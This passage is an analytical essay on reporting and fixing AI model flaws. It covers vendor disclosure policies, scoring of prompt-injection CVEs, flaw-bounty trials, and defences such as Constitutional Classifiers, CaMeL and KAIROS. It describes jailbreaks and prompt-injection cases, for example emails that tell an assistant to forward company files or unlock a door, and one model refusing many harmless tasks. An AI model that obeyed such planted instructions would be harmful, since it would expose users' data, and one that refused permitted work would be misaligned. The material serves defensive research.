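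SSVC requires judgement too. CISA gave two prompt injection flaws in Salesforce's coding tools, CVE-2025-10875 and CVE-2025-64320, the same CVSS ratings, for a score of 6.5. Under SSVC, it decided that an attacker could automate exploitation of only the second. It also rated the technical impact of both as "total", although its CVSS ratings gave them a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability.

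Severity scores for harmful outputs may have to depend on the customer. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* supports using CVSS for many AI security findings but recommends customer-specific scoring for AI safety. Intigriti runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, so it has a commercial interest in scores that its customers accept. Still, a chatbot that gives wrong doses of medicine is more dangerous in a hospital than in a shoe shop, even if it makes the mistake equally often in both.

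## Will a vendor accept a report of bad model behaviour?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak and measures how often it works still needs someone to report it to. Many software companies publish a disclosure policy, which explains where to send reports, which products and flaws are in scope, and what kinds of testing are allowed. Some also pay for valid reports, an arrangement called a "bug bounty". If a flaw is out of scope, the person who reports it may get no payment, no promise of a reply, and less legal protection.

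### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories such as model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, through web searches and in `security.txt` files, a standard place for a website's security contact.

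The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Most of the rest gave only a contact address. Model providers did best, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms.

The researchers then sorted the contents of the 168 policies they found into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal terms. Only 48 vendors, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers searched these vendors' policies for AI terms, collected 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages and agreed strongly (kappa = 0.82).

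The table below shows how many policies put each kind of flaw in or out of scope.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoning training data | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
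| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

(The counts are safer than the study's percentages, which put the acceptance rate for hallucination at 17% in one place and 14% in another.)

Vendors tend to accept a flaw readily when their policy describes it by its effect on security, such as a stranger reading a customer's data. They are much less willing when the policy describes it as a jailbreak or a false answer. The same incident can fit both descriptions, so a researcher whose jailbreak exposes another customer's address has a better chance of acceptance if the report's title mentions the exposed address.

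Only five policies mention adversarial examples, though, so "four out of five" is weak evidence about the industry. The row for harmful output may also combine two different problems, because its label covers insecure output as well. A vendor that won't accept reports of offensive text might still want to know that its product runs a model's output as code.

### The reasons vendors give

Vendors most often excluded an AI flaw because it had no demonstrable effect on security, a reason eight of them gave. Google, for example, points out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, though this is less convincing for output such as instructions for making poison.

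Seven vendors said the behaviour was expected. Skyscanner, a travel search company, calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". But a company can expect people to jailbreak its chatbot and still want to hear about a new method that works nearly every time.

Five vendors excluded flaws that people can't reliably reproduce. Meta's policy, for instance, rules out issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". A vendor needs some way to check a report, but a strict version of this rule would exclude a jailbreak that works on 3% of attempts, even though an attacker with 100 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

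Four vendors considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". That may well be true, but it mainly shows that bug bounties, where people expect a quick fix, are a poor way to handle these problems. Customers may have even more need of a warning when nobody can remove the flaw.

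Piao and colleagues argue that expecting an AI product to prevent harm is a new demand on software, since nobody expects a spelling checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. The comparison favours the vendors, but it is limited because an AI product can write the letter itself.

### Silence is not refusal

The study sorts the vendors into three groups, and calls one group of 46 "proactive" because they explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain in some detail what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, mostly just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct people to a separate channel that pays nothing.

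The largest group, with 115 vendors, is "silent". These companies take reports, but their policies don't mention AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", a slightly misleading name, since 96 of them are simply the companies with no reporting channel. Only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. One of those, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary. (The 46 proactive vendors and these seven make 53, five more than the 48 that the study counts as mentioning AI flaws.)

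A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may well accept a report of one. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, is one such vendor, and it has fixed an AI flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Another 49 use bug bounty platforms that have added AI categories to their reporting forms, so a researcher can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the company wants the report.

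A friendly policy doesn't guarantee a good response either. Piao and colleagues read policies and did not submit test reports, so their study can't show which vendors reply, pay or fix anything. They also couldn't see the terms of ten private programmes, and Gartner's lists leave out many smaller companies. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier.

Only 33 programmes published their rewards for AI flaws. Of these, 20 offered the same rates as for other flaws, nine offered more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four offered less.

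### What goes wrong in public

Piao and colleagues compared the vendors' policies with the AI Incident Database, where they found 320 incidents involving those vendors up to the end of 2024. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents, and misinformation for another 15%. Only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Model copying and adversarial examples get a lot of attention in the policies of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, but each made up less than a tenth of the incidents.

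The mismatch is real, but part of it comes from how people find out about failures. The database relies on news reports and public submissions. A chatbot's racist answer makes a good story and anyone can take a screenshot of it, while a company may never notice somebody has copied its model. The incident counts are therefore a poor guide to how common less visible attacks are.

They also don't show that a bug bounty is the right place for complaints about discrimination. Piao and colleagues don't argue that it is, but they recommend that vendors at least set up a dedicated channel for safety reports, track the trends and share data with outside researchers.

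Policies have also lagged behind research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model through its answers, but no vendor said it wanted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The study dates prompt injection's appearance in the policy of Asana, a work-management company, to 2020, which would make it an exception. That date is hard to believe because Willison coined the term only in 2022.

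### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google used to handle many complaints about AI under its rules for "abuse risks". The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define these as product features that can cause unexpected damage when somebody uses them in an unexpected way. Under these rules, an abuse risk is often "inherent to product features" and needs protections that stop large-scale exploitation, rather than the fix that a security vulnerability needs.

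In October 2025, Google launched a separate reward programme for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google encourages people to report them by other means. But two of the qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* are prompt injections. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

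*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its reward programme. Google directs reports of the fourth kind, content that breaks its rules, to other channels. So Google seems to pay for an injection that opens a door or leaks the contents of a mailbox, but not for one that only changes what the model writes. Microsoft and GitHub make a similar distinction for their own AI assistants.

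Security researchers report to OpenAI through a form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, while a separate form on OpenAI's own site takes reports of content that breaks its policies. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers makes the same distinction. But Longpre and colleagues note that the same flaw can fall under more than one of OpenAI's reporting options.

Anthropic takes reports of ordinary vulnerabilities through the HackerOne platform. It also has a model safety bounty, announced in August 2024, which is still open only to invited researchers, according to Longpre and colleagues. The bounty covers universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many forbidden requests. This follows the distinction Goodfellow drew for image classifiers between a single error and a method that produces errors on demand. A universal jailbreak is also more useful for the company to study than a single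 bad answer.

### Judging a model by its own description

All these policies leave the decision to the vendor. To limit that power, Cattell and colleagues propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in which an independent panel would judge disputed reports against the model's documentation.

The documentation is an extended "model card", a public description of a model and its uses. It includes the system's intent, meaning what the system is for and how well it should work. A company might promise, for example, that its malware detector misses no more than 10% of malicious files. The card also includes a scope, which lists known problems that the company doesn't plan to fix within about a year, such as a trick for disguising files. A report about that trick would fail because the company has already admitted the problem.

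The card describes the whole system, so a vendor's obligations for the same model can differ between products. For example, a developer may warn that its language model sometimes produces hate speech. If a company adds a filter to that model and promises that its chatbot won't produce hate speech, a report that some gets through is valid.

A report then goes through these steps:

1. The reporter submits inputs, the outputs that the model should not have given, and an argument that they contradict the card.
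2. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour violates the intent and falls within the scope. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to the panel.

The malware detector shows why a panel might need more than the reporter's evidence. Suppose its maker promised a miss rate of 10%, and someone submits 100 malicious files, 30 of which it missed. That would be strong evidence against the promise if the files were a fair sample. But if the reporter tested 300 files and left out 200 that the detector caught, it missed 30 of 300, which is the promised rate. The vendor may have data that settles the question but includes customers' files. The panel could examine that data privately and, if it doesn't support the vendor, accept the report.

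Cattell and colleagues also want the system to store accepted examples and test them automatically on later versions of the model, because a problem can return after retraining.

The proposal depends heavily on the model card. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for an early model from Mistral, a French AI company that intended its model as a component of other systems. Someone reporting a flaw in the Mistral model can cite few claims that its behaviour contradicts. No standard specifies what a card must contain, which the researchers list as an obstacle to their plan.

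### Two days at DEF CON

In August 2024, organisers tried the idea at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the vendor's side. The targets were OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers. The organisers deliberately wrote a model card with claims too ambitious for any model to meet.

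Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The judges assessed whether each reported problem was significant, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide cases where the model behaved well.

Judging was slow because each report was a small scientific argument. The panel sent most of them back at the first check. Many participants submitted a single prompt that got a harmful answer, since one working demonstration is enough in ordinary security research. But everyone expects a model to fail sometimes, so one harmful answer didn't show a systematic flaw.

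During the first day, the panel changed its rules to pay $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then produced so many single jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. Both the original standard and the later change frustrated one security engineer, but he kept talking to the panel and learned to build a stronger case. He left with $2,350, including several $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

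It was also hard to tell which part of the system had failed. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction. Participants couldn't see this setup, and the judges discovered only while processing reports that it was more permissive than they had expected.

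Some decisions required knowledge that a security team may not have. The judges had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous, and whether a question was harmful if the user had an innocent reason to ask it. Some content is illegal or taboo in one country and welcome in another. McGregor and colleagues suggest that if a company can't judge reports about a particular use, it should exclude that use and train its model to refuse requests for it.

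A participant with a background in policy research found a different weakness. The model card claimed that OLMo supported all common uses, but he showed that it readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice, which shows that a vendor can resolve a valid complaint by narrowing its claims about the model. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to make responsible users less likely to repeat the mistake of the lawyers who filed invented precedents in court. That seems optimistic, since few people read a model card before asking a question, and the new wording didn't stop OLMo from answering.

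The trial was a good test of whether hackers can learn to write this kind of report, but a weaker test of the independent panel, because the judges came from OLMo's developer and its partner in the safety programme. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases but could not overrule the vendor. The judges could talk to participants in person, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have worked otherwise. For online programmes, they recommend better tools and a way to screen reporters by their past record.

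### One flaw, many vendors

When the same flaw affects several vendors, it isn't enough for one of them to consider the report fairly. In *Talking Trojan*, Boucher and Anderson (2022) studied what happened after researchers reported two related flaws to many companies at once. Both flaws exploit the way computers encode text. For instance, an invisible character in the middle of a word can change how software processes the word without changing how it looks to a reader.

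One of the flaws, Trojan Source, used such tricks to make the code a human reviewer sees differ from the code the software runs. The other, Bad Characters, fooled systems that process human language and affected almost all the large ones, according to *Talking Trojan*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The researchers told nineteen suppliers of programming tools about the first flaw and four suppliers of language systems about the second, according to another post on the blog. Piao and colleagues report that the language suppliers responded little and that most did not fix the flaw at the time.

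Four suppliers are too few to show how the AI industry behaves, but the case shows how much depends on the person who finds the flaw. These researchers had to identify each affected supplier, find its reporting channel and follow up on the response. If they had told only one supplier, the others might not have learned of the flaw until it became public.

The problem is worse when companies build products on someone else's model. A person who finds a flaw in a travel company's chatbot may not know which model it uses, and the travel company can't retrain that model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them.

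*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for wider reform. Piao and colleagues summarise its main requests as standardised reports, legal protection for researchers, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. Longpre and colleagues have since built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that covers standardised reports and relays.

One study began by comparing 12 reporting systems, run by AI companies, security agencies and incident databases, and consulting 49 experts. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while one from MITRE had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed, and developers complained that reports often left out details they needed. For a report about Claude, those details would include the version, the mode, and whether the person used Anthropic's website or another company's product.

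FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it or have the tool send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

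The tool accepts a much wider range of reports than Cattell and colleagues' Coordinated Flaw Disclosure does. Its definition of a flaw includes behaviour that violates an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so a developer can't rule out a report by writing a vague model card. But the tool can't make anyone act, and a company that doesn't treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities can still decline a well-organised report. The panel in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure addresses that problem but does little to notify other vendors, so the two proposals would work better together.

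There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had already found, which helped improve the form but didn't measure its effect. They also acknowledge that sending reports of unfixed flaws to many recipients creates risks. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports, but each extra recipient is another place a report could leak from.

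### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a chatbot's safeguards usually means asking for things that its terms of use forbid. A researcher who does this could lose access to the service or face a legal threat. A "safe harbour" is a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others.

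Such a promise may not cover much of what AI safety researchers do. If it applies only to testing within a programme's scope, a company that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty could also remove the protection for people who study them. McGregor and colleagues therefore want policies that protect independent testing even where a company has no formal programme. US copyright law has some exemptions for security research, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited.

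A company also can't give permission to break the criminal law. In many places it is illegal even to possess child sexual abuse material, including model-generated images, so a researcher who saves such an output as evidence may commit a crime. FLARE-AI stops people before they can submit a report of this kind and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its form.

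## What counts as fixing a model's behaviour?

A vendor that accepts a report still has to decide what to do about the flaw. Django's patch was a fix, because it removed the cause of the bug and anyone could check that it had. Mitigations, such as network barriers and traffic filters, leave the cause in place. Spring and colleagues expect machine learning systems to need both fixes and mitigations, as other systems do.

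Developers respond to flaws in a model's behaviour mainly by retraining the model, adding a filter, changing the model's instructions, or limiting what the surrounding software lets the model do. Retraining looks the most like a patch, because only it changes the weights that produce the behaviour.

### Retraining the model

The most widely studied defence against altered pictures is adversarial training. For each training picture, the program searches for the small change that most increases the model's error. It then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered picture correctly. The program has to repeat the search throughout training, because each adjustment can create new weak points.

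*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary classifiers. The models come from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with the same four attacks. For most of the models, the tests limited how far the attacker could change any one pixel, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Limit per pixel | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered pictures | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost on unaltered pictures |
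|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 labels) | 0.031 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 labels) | 0.031 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 labels) | 0.016 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same design, or of a similar design where Bunzel couldn't find an exact match. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points.

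The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.3% under attack. An attacker who stays within the limit can therefore still make about one in five of its correct answers wrong. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, so a company that chose the robust model would accept nearly 13 times as many mistakes on those pictures. That may be worthwhile for a login camera, but probably not for a photo album.

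Accuracy under four attacks is also only an upper bound on how well a model resists attack, since a better attack could lower it. It doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who ignores the perturbation limit and puts a sticker on the object. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, and even the best were far from solving the narrow problem that the perturbation limit defines.

Developers of language models do something similar when they collect successful attacks and train the model to refuse or ignore them. This training may not protect against attacks that look different from the examples, and it can make a model too cautious. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 97 harmless office and travel tasks from a test of prompt injection defences. The model refused 52 of them, although none contained an attack. The researchers suspect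 that it associated the test's setting with attacks, so it may refuse much less in real use.

### Adding a filter

A filter is a separate check on what goes into a model or comes out of it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, which Anthropic designed to stop universal jailbreaks that draw out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

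Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model then generates many requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs vary them by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the model that writes the answers.

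Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of a classifier-protected model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some people extracted harmful information. One apparent success was due to an ordinary bug that let the software keep sending text for a short while after the classifier had triggered a stop. A programmer could patch that bug regardless of the classifier's error rate.

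The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the early version, which refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more usable version and tested it with automated attacks that it had not seen in training. This version refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the share of refused requests in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

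Testers later found ways around this design, partly because the second classifier received the answers without the questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks the two together. It first runs a probe, a check that takes very little compute and uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Only the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of real traffic, go to a classifier that takes more compute.

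| | Earlier design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Serious jailbreaks found | 13 in about 695,000 attempts | 1 in about 198,000 attempts |
| Rate per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |

A "serious" jailbreak here is one that got detailed enough answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The new design uses far less compute. The evidence that it is stronger is weaker than it looks in the table, because one success in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the earlier design's 0.019. Still, testers had found four jailbreaks that worked on all the questions in the earlier design, and they found none in the new one in 1,736 hours. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find such jailbreaks in an intermediate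 version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own like-for-like comparison the earlier design refused only 0.073%. These figures aren't rates of false refusals, since some of the refused requests were presumably real attempts to get forbidden information. Scientists are the most likely to be refused wrongly, because the researchers noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

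A filter doesn't change the model, so anyone who can reach the model without the filter gets the old behaviour. The filter also covers only the subjects on its list. These two systems, for example, offer no protection against an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward a file.

### Changing the instructions

The easiest response is to change how the developer prompts the model. A developer can do this in an afternoon and undo it just as quickly. Two common techniques against prompt injection are to mark text that comes from outside and to repeat the user's request after it, so that the model doesn't ignore the request.

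Such changes can look effective. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested several defences on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which some of the text contains planted instructions. Each defence had 576 runs, one for each combination of 16 tasks, 9 attackers' goals and 4 styles of attack. With no defence, 4.3% of the attacks succeeded. More careful instructions reduced that to 1.9%, and the model completed about as many tasks as before (87.7%, against 86.6%).

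But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts written before the defence existed, and a real attacker can change the text after it fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks designed for each defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against the two techniques of marking outside text and repeating the request rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. The 12 included defences that had retrained the model on examples of attacks, and none proved robust.

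This result is the most important one for judging whether a repair worked, because a low attack success rate in a defence's own evaluation may show only that the old attacks have stopped working. However, the study assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and often detailed knowledge of the defence, because it tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not how much effort and computing power that would take. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker much less and still found that fixed tests often greatly overstate protection, although some defences that restrict an agent's actions held up.

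### Limiting what the model can do

The fourth response is to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instruction, and to limit the consequences when it does. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes this approach furthest. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

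1. One language model, the privileged one, reads only the user's request. It writes a short program: fetch the last email, get Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. For the second step it calls another language model, the quarantined one, which reads the email and returns an address. This model can't use any tools.
3. The software records that the address came from an email, which anyone could have written.
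4. Before sending the reminder, the software checks a policy. If the address is already known and trusted, the message goes out. Otherwise the software can ask the user to approve it.

If the email also contains the instruction "forward all the company's files to me", nothing happens, because no step in the program forwards files and the model that wrote the program was never given the email. This is similar to the parameterised query that stopped wiley, since outside text can fill a slot in the plan but can't become a new command. The attacker can still try to fill the slot with a wrong address. An earlier design of Willison's, which also used two models, had this gap, and CaMeL records where each value came from to close it.

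With CaMeL, the assistant finishes fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper presents a rival system, so its researchers had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who were extending CaMeL, tested five models on a different set of 112 professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The researchers first had to document exactly what each tool returns, because the planning model has to write code to handle a result without seeing it.

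Better models should therefore reduce the loss in performance, but they can't remove it. When an employee tells an assistant to do what Anna's email asks, the steps are in the email, which the planner isn't allowed to read. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have a similar difficulty at every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write in advance what to do for each screen that might appear. Plans grew from about 5 tool calls to about 41, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also mislead the model that reads the screen, for instance with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and make the agent follow a branch that the planner had written for another purpose.

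CaMeL's protection also depends on what happens at its boundaries. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each with its own CaMeL. One agent put text from a database into its request to another, and the second agent treated the whole request as trusted. In a test with 949 attacks on each of five models, the success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent. All the remaining successes came through this gap. When the researchers sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels, no attacks succeeded. Much like Django's flaw, this one had a cause that could be found and a repair that could be checked.

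*The Same Zero* has a smaller example. Its own defence checks where an agent is about to send something by looking at fields with names such as "recipient". The email tool in AgentDojo calls its field "recipients", so the check would have missed it. Adding the plural to a list of field names is also an ordinary patch.

CaMeL's policies also have limits. The software checks them one action at a time, so they can't easily express a rule like "close every incident ticket before you finish", as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. Somebody also has to write and maintain them. If the software asks for approval too often, people start saying yes to everything, and their approval, the last safeguard, becomes the weakest one. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any scheme that requires ordinary users to think about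 security policies.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that delays decisions about what to block, which is meant to keep more of the agent's usefulness. The system runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and intercepts every file change and network request. Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that will run whenever the agent saves its work, which is common and usually harmless. KAIROS makes the change in a temporary copy and lets the agent carry on. If the script later tries to send a private key to a stranger, KAIROS blocks the request and discards the script. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as with no defence.

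In KAIROS, a language model decides the doubtful cases, and an attacker might persuade it to allow something harmful. Relying on the model seems to have weakened security little in these tests, since attacks succeeded about as often under a strict setting that refuses every doubtful case. Under that setting, the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. KAIROS guarantees that nothing leaves the virtual machine without a decision, but not that the decision is right.

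Design limits of this kind control an agent's actions. Hempel and colleagues explicitly exclude harm that comes from the agent's written answer alone, which is how most jailbreaks and hallucinations cause harm. Restricting a chatbot's tools will not stop it from describing a poison or inventing a legal precedent.

### Old versions and copies

Django's patch changed only how a website handled one setting, so site owners risked little by installing it. A new version of a model may answer almost every request a little differently. Developers who have adjusted their instructions and tests to one version often "pin" their application to it, meaning the application keeps calling that version after newer ones come out.

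In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may still fail against attacks that aren't in the test. An application pinned to GPT-4.1 gets no benefit from this difference. A low attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the model's completion rate on harmless tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest model, followed only 2.1% of the injected instructions, but it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may simply have been bad at carrying out any instructions.

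Developers may have good reason to delay an upgrade. Suppose an old model gets 500 of 10,000 requests wrong and its replacement gets 400 wrong. If the two models share 300 of those mistakes, the new one fixes 200 old failures and introduces 100 new ones. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but a business that depends on some of the 100 newly failing requests is worse off, and it can't install the 200 fixes without the 100 failures. Adversarial training has the same problem on a larger scale, since for every point by which it reduces accuracy, there are pictures it gets wrong that an ordinary model would have labelled correctly.

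A company that hosts its models can make customers move to the new version by shutting down the old one, which protects everyone but breaks some customers' applications. It can also put a filter in front of both versions, and this option is one of the strongest arguments for filters. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's newer design, which uses a probe that depends on the internal numbers of one particular model, so the company has to train another probe for each model it wants to protect.

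Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't shut down the copies that people keep, retrain and build products on. Ordinary software has the same problem, and some websites surely still run an unpatched Django. But those sites' owners are the potential victims of the bug, so they have a reason to upgrade once they hear about it. So does a company that runs a downloaded model as an email assistant and learns that a new version resists prompt injection better. Jailbreaks are different because the user wants the model to be vulnerable. Someone who wants instructions for a poison will prefer the old copy, and will leave out any filter that came with it. A later fix to published weights can therefore protect users who adopt it from attacks by others, but it does almost nothing to stop users from harming others with the model.

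### Is a known failure rate good enough?

Most repairs to a model's behaviour therefore leave some failures behind. A vendor could acknowledge this by closing a report as "mitigated to a known rate" instead of "fixed". Willison thinks a rate is the wrong goal. In application security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. If websites had relied on defences against SQL injection that failed 1% of the time, attackers would have compromised them.

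Spam filtering is a counterexample, because people use email even though every filter misses some spam. But an email assistant that follows a malicious instruction can do more harm than a missed spam message. If a filter stops 99% of 1,000 spam messages, recipients have ten to delete. An email assistant that ignores the same share of 1,000 malicious instructions still follows ten, and may send a stranger ten sets of company files.

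Malware detection is a closer comparison, because one missed file can do serious damage. Companies still accept imperfect scanners because they usually have other protections, such as backups and limits on what programs may do. Gmail's file sorter is a good precedent for AI. Google deployed the strengthened model even though a well-resourced attacker could still sometimes fool it. This was sensible because the new model was much better than the old one and Google had other checks in place.

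"Mitigated to a known rate" is a doubtful description for jailbreaks and prompt injections, because their rates come mainly from tests. Many victims of a prompt injection would never notice it, and few incidents are recorded. An email provider, by contrast, sees real spam every day, and users report the messages it missed, so its estimate reflects what spammers are doing now. The 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also had measured rates, but most of these were badly wrong once the attacker adapted. Even a retest with no successful attacks sets only an upper limit on the rate for attacks like those in the test.

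A low attack success rate can count as a fix if testers who could adapt their attacks have measured it, the vendor measures it again for each new version, and a single failure is tolerable. The Constitutional Classifiers come fairly close to meeting the first two conditions. The third is harder to judge for weapons than for spam. Anthropic argues that a would-be weapon-maker without expertise needs reliable help with many separate questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one or two of them is much less dangerous than a universal one. If that is right, a low success rate does protect people in this case, because the attacker has to succeed repeatedly.

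An attacker who wants one file needs to succeed only once. At KAIROS's attack success rate of 2.7%, 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. A low success rate therefore isn't enough for an assistant with access to valuable files, and the developer should remove either that access or the assistant's means of sending files out wherever the job allows. Spring and colleagues count retiring a vulnerable system as a fix, and taking a language model off a task it can't do safely is also a fix.

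Vendors could also report the status of an attack's data route separately from that of the model's underlying weakness. After an attack like EchoLeak, a company could record when it closed the route by which the data left and let others check the fix. The same record would list the model's tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources as still open, with how often this happened in the latest test and the version tested.

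## Do legal duties on security and incident reporting cover model behaviour?

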